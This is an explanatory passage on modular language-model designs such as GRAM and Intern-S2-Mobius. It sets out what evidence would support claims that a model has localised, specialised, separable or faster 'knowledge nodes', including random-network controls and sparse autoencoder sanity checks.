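*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extended the approach to several modules at once. Its method, GRAM, comes from AE Studio and Anthropic and adds small networks to each feed-forward layer, one for each category of knowledge that could be misused. A core, which includes the attention layers, runs for all text and learns general knowledge. Instead of a router, labels on the training data determine which modules run and which weights are updated. After training, an operator can switch each module on or off, for instance according to how much they trust a user.

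The alternative is to train a separate model on filtered data for each combination of permitted subjects, which Anthropic considers far too expensive for the largest models. According to *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a single GRAM model approximates five models trained on differently filtered data. AE Studio reports that this holds for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the largest of which is about 20 times the size of the Wikipedia model. GRAM is the largest test so far of gradient routing with removable modules, and it comes closest to a set of knowledge nodes that someone can combine at will.

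The modules can still interfere with each other. During training, the software sometimes activates extra modules at random, and doing this too often makes the core worse. GRAM also needs category labels, so it keeps the main drawback of choosing subjects in advance. This drawback matters less here than in a general-purpose model, because a developer who wants to restrict access to dangerous knowledge already has a short list of subjects.

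GRAM is a way to control what a model knows, and its developers don't present it as a way to make the model faster. Since the core always runs and the modules are small additions to it, switching one off would probably save little time. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary. It hasn't used GRAM in its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

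## What evidence would a claim about knowledge nodes need?

A name can make a claim sound proven before anyone has tested it. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers against naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the parts would have. His example was a programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND", which assumes what the programmer still has to show. He suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understands something. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revived the warning and used McDermott's term for such names, "wishful mnemonics".

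Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, found the same habit in newer work, where technical terms have everyday meanings that bring in associations nobody has argued for. One example is "thought vectors". Another is "reading comprehension", which now often means accurate predictions on one particular dataset. They don't want to ban such terms, which can be a useful source of ideas if researchers qualify them.

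"Knowledge node", "expert" and "memory" are suggestive terms too. Suppose a developer says only that "block 34" makes a model answer chemistry questions faster. A reader would want to know how well the model answers those questions without block 34, what else goes wrong when the block is removed, whether the block works alone, and exactly what the developer timed. The table uses these questions to give one test for each part of the claim.

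| Part of the claim | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Localised | A search finds the same unit however someone phrases the question | Random units of equal size, and the same search on a network with random weights |
| Specialised | Switching the unit off harms the named knowledge and little else | Other units that matter as much to the model overall |
| Separable | The unit and the shared core still work without the other units | The core alone, and the core with the wrong unit |
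| Faster | The model needs less time or memory at equal accuracy | A tuned matched baseline, and the same model without the division by subject |

### Localised: would the search find a node anywhere?

If a search picks ten neurons for a fact, researchers should test them on phrasings that the search didn't use. Many facts failed this test in experiments by Chen and colleagues. Researchers should also draw, say, 999 random sets of ten neurons from the same layers. If none of these sets has as large an effect on the new phrasings, the effect is probably not luck.

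The number of neurons searched also matters. The version of BERT in which Dai and colleagues looked for neurons linked to Dublin has 36,864 feed-forward neurons. If a researcher tests each one for a link with chemistry, and unrelated neurons pass the test 5 per cent of the time, about 1,840 will pass even if none is linked to chemistry.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous case of this mistake. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis of the time, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number.

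The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are random. For 300 sentences from film reviews, several internal measurements of the model correlated with whether the review was positive. A standard statistical correction should remove these correlations. But a simple classifier trained on the model's activations also did better than chance, and a correction doesn't help there. Even a random network's activations carry some information about which words it received. Researchers have to compare their results with the same analysis on a random network to find out how much comes from training.

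In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding features, on the activations of both trained and random models. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In one random version of each model, they replaced every weight with a random number but kept the average and spread of each matrix.

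The researchers scored each feature by having a language model describe it from texts that activated it, then use the description to judge whether marked words in other texts had activated it too. In many settings, the features of random models scored about as well as those of trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. The test can detect failure, because scores fell close to chance when the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred.

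A likely reason is that a random network still treats each token consistently. The word "acid" enters it as the same vector each time, so an autoencoder can find an "acid feature" in a network that has learned no chemistry. The random models' features did mostly respond to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. Someone who claims to have found a chemistry feature should therefore show that it responds to chemistry expressed in many different words, not just that it is easy to describe.

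Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, so they could check which ones the autoencoders found. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of four modern autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions. The fourth found 43 per cent. All four still rebuilt the activations fairly well, accounting for 71 per cent of the variation.

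One study used activations from real language models to compare ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which a major part was fixed at random values or limited in how far it could move from them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well people or software could interpret the features, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. For editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. One restricted version still had a lot of room to fit the data, because it let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Both studies show that a good score on the usual measures is weak evidence that any particular feature is real, but neither shows that sparse autoencoders never find real features.

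### Specialised: what else breaks?

For the second test, researchers switch a unit off and compare two losses:

selectivity = (loss on the named subject) − (average loss on other subjects)

If disabling a unit lowers accuracy from 70 to 45 per cent on chemistry and from 70 to 68 per cent on everything else, the selectivity is 23 points, the difference between the two drops. The other subjects should include close neighbours such as biology and physics, because a unit isn't a chemistry node if disabling it also badly lowers accuracy on biology, even if poetry is unaffected. They should also include grammar, since Niu and colleagues found grammar in the same layers as facts.

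Switching off random neurons is too weak a control, because most of them do little. A better control switches off units that normally contribute as much to the layer's output as the supposed node does. Wang, Xu and colleagues had no such control when they blocked the "standing committee" of experts.

Interventions of this kind seem more trustworthy than correlations, but they can make a unit look more or less important than it is. A unit may look unimportant because other units can do the same job, as happens with some facts in GPT-2. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this "overdetermination". Researchers can reduce this risk by switching off the suspected backups too, alone and in combination.

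A unit may also look important even though the model never uses it. The paper cites work by Makelov and colleagues (2023) on "subspace patching", in which researchers copy one direction of a model's activations from one prompt to another. In a simplified case with two neurons, the first has the value 2 when the text is about Paris and 0 when it is about Seattle, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but a positive value would cause a later layer to raise the score of "Paris". The activations are (2, 0) for Paris and (0, 0) for Seattle, and neither neuron affects the answer.

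Now a researcher tests the diagonal direction, in which both neurons rise together. The part of (2, 0) that lies along this diagonal is (1, 1). Copying it into the Seattle prompt sets the second neuron to 1, and the model moves towards "Paris". This switches on a pathway that was idle in both original prompts, yet the experiment appears to have found where the model represents the city. Checking each neuron separately would expose the problem. Hase and colleagues give a related warning that a fact can be easy to edit in a layer where tracing finds no sign of it.

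### Separable: does the node add anything to the core?

A chemistry node passes the third test if the model can still answer chemistry questions after an engineer deletes the nodes for history, law and every other subject. The result means little without the core's score alone. If the full model scores 70 per cent on chemistry, the core with the chemistry node scores 66 and the core alone scores 64, the node works without the other nodes but adds only two percentage points. Testing the core with the history node instead shows whether those two points come from chemistry knowledge or just from having more weights.

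Developers should also train an ordinary model the same size as the core and node together. If it does equally well on chemistry, separating the knowledge hasn't improved any of the specialists, although the modular model may still be convenient because one training run yields many of them. The EMO experiments included several of these controls, such as random sets of experts and small models trained from scratch.

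### Faster: what produces the gain?

The time a model takes to write an answer is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. A developer can lower either number, but only the time per token depends much on how many weights the hardware reads. A report on speed should therefore give both numbers, along with the hardware, the number format, the total memory and, especially for MoE models, the batch size.

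Equal accuracy is harder to arrange than equal size. One way is to time ordinary models of several sizes, plot their accuracy against time, and use the plot to estimate how long an ordinary model would take to match the modular one. The ordinary models also need as much tuning as the new design. Lipton and Steinhardt describe work by Melis and colleagues showing that a series of published gains in language modelling came from better training settings rather than the new architectures credited with them. With equal tuning, a barely modified network design from 1997 performed best.

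To test whether dividing knowledge by subject caused the gain, developers need more than a fair comparison. They can train the same model again with the subject labels shuffled, so that each module learns from a random mixture of documents. The number and size of the modules stay the same, and so does the number of weights the hardware reads. If the shuffled model is as fast and as accurate, the speed comes from running fewer weights, regardless of what they contain.

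Few studies in the field fully meet this standard. Even DeepSeek's carefully matched comparison of Engram with an MoE model measured quality but not speed. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that removing parts one at a time is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that it can be impractical. Most groups may be unable to train a large model twice, but a smaller pair of models would still be informative.

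### A knowledge base made of algebra

Guo and Chen (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in Transformers*, propose a transformer in which all layers consult one shared table of knowledge, E. Each row of E is an entry. With the tokens' vectors as the rows of H, a layer computes

C = ReLU(QKᵀ/√d + b(E)) V + b₂, where Q = HW_Q, K = EW_K and V = EW_V

Here d is the length of each key. The layer compares each token's query with a key for every entry, ignores entries whose match is below a threshold set by b(E), and adds up the values of the rest. Each layer has its own W_Q, W_K and W_V, so layers can match and use the same entries differently.

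If E doesn't change while the model runs, engineers can do some of the multiplication in advance. They set W₁ = W_Q(EW_K)ᵀ/√d, W₂ = EW_V and b₁ = b(E), and the formula becomes

C = ReLU(HW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

This is an ordinary feed-forward layer. The derivation is correct, and it makes the key-value reading by Geva and colleagues more explicit by showing how a table, a set of keys and a set of values can combine into the two usual matrices.

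Guo and Chen say their architecture is equivalent to a standard transformer if the table is trained with the rest of the model. Because they expect identical performance, they leave experiments to later work on outside databases. The paper contains no trained model or measurements.

Every layer of the new design is a feed-forward layer, but a truly shared table can't reproduce every set of feed-forward layers. Suppose the table has two entries with one number each, 1 and 2, and each layer multiplies both by its own factor to get its values. One layer can have the values 1 and 2, and another 5 and 10, but no layer can have 1 and 3. An ordinary transformer can use 1 and 2 in one layer and 1 and 3 in the next. Longer entries, (1, 1) and (2, 3), would solve this, but the table would then hold both layers' weights side by side, and the layers would share nothing. An experiment is therefore needed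 to find out whether a model with a compact shared table performs as well as an ordinary transformer.

The algebra also holds for any weights, so by this argument a feed-forward layer with random weights would also use an "implicit knowledge base". The proof can't show that the entries contain knowledge, that each entry concerns one subject, or that anyone could remove it cleanly.

Guo and Chen don't claim that their modular design is faster, and their own comparison lists its efficiency as "potentially lower". They do suggest that retrieving only a few entries could reduce computation. A feed-forward layer in GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons, so a layer that used 1,000 entries would do about a fiftieth of the arithmetic, plus the computation needed for the search. How much the search would add is unknown, and the layer would also need to give good answers without the other entries. Guo and Chen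 present the paper as a theoretical framework, but its design is clear enough for someone to test.

### A fourfold speed-up

*Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a model built on a similar idea. In the Mobius architecture, the feed-forward weights form a shared "Memory", split into experts, and the attention layers are "Reasoners" that use it repeatedly. The team converted Qwen3.5-35B, a 35-billion-parameter MoE model, to this design. They trained it on about a trillion more tokens, then fine-tuned it on examples and with reinforcement learning. The report says the converted model is nearly four times as fast "end-to-end" as Qwen3.5-35B, with similar scores.

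The factor refers to request throughput over several benchmarks, which is the number of answers the system finishes in a given time, not the speed per token. The team acknowledges that the shared memory makes each pass through the model less efficient, because the hardware has to fetch weights from a larger pool. They attribute the gain mainly to shorter answers.

Two worked examples in the report show how large this effect can be. On a linear algebra question, Mobius used 516 tokens and Qwen used 2,364, or 4.6 times as many. Qwen used 1,147 of its tokens repeating and rechecking its derivation, a step that Mobius skipped, and 595 on the final answer, where Mobius used 157. On a photosynthesis question, Mobius used 472 tokens and Qwen used 1,649, or 3.5 times as many. If these examples are typical, shorter answers could account for the whole fourfold gain.

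The team suggests that Mobius does its checking internally, but says the mechanism isn't established. Shorter text alone can't show whether the checking is internal. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that a model's written reasoning is output, and studying it doesn't reveal the computation behind it.

The further training is another possible cause. Developers can teach an ordinary model to write less by rewarding short answers, and the report cites several methods for this. The training evidently changed other things too, since the score on a set of biology tasks rose from 3.8 to 51.4, probably because the new training data covered such tasks. To separate the two causes, the team would need to give Qwen3.5 the same extra training in its original architecture and time that model too, but they report no such control. The text of the report also doesn't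 state the hardware or batch size behind the factor of four. The model card, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Mobius*, recommends a setting in which the model drafts four tokens at a time, which can itself affect speed.

The converted model is also a weak example of shared memory. If every layer drew freely on the whole pool, expert use would look similar across layers. In the 35-billion-parameter model, each layer still tends to use its own group of experts, which the team interprets as a trace of Qwen's original structure. A smaller Mobius model that the team trained from scratch used its experts much more evenly, but the speed claim isn't about that model.

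The report also doesn't test whether the two parts do what their names suggest. The team could switch off some of the Memory and check whether the model loses facts but still reasons well about facts in the prompt. Even if the model passed this test, the design would separate knowledge from reasoning but would have no node for a subject such as chemistry or history. The team hopes that a future version could keep most of the knowledge on a drive and fetch it when needed, but says this will take substantial work.

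The converted Mobius model beat Qwen on seven of nine general tests and raised the average from 65.1 to 67.9, so its shorter answers didn't lower its overall accuracy. The comparison between models trained from scratch is better controlled. The team trained two MoE models with seven billion parameters, about one billion of them active, on a trillion tokens each. Mobius reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score after 62.6 per cent of the data. This is evidence that the architecture learns more from the same text, at least as measured by MMLU, but it doesn't measure how long either model takes to answer.
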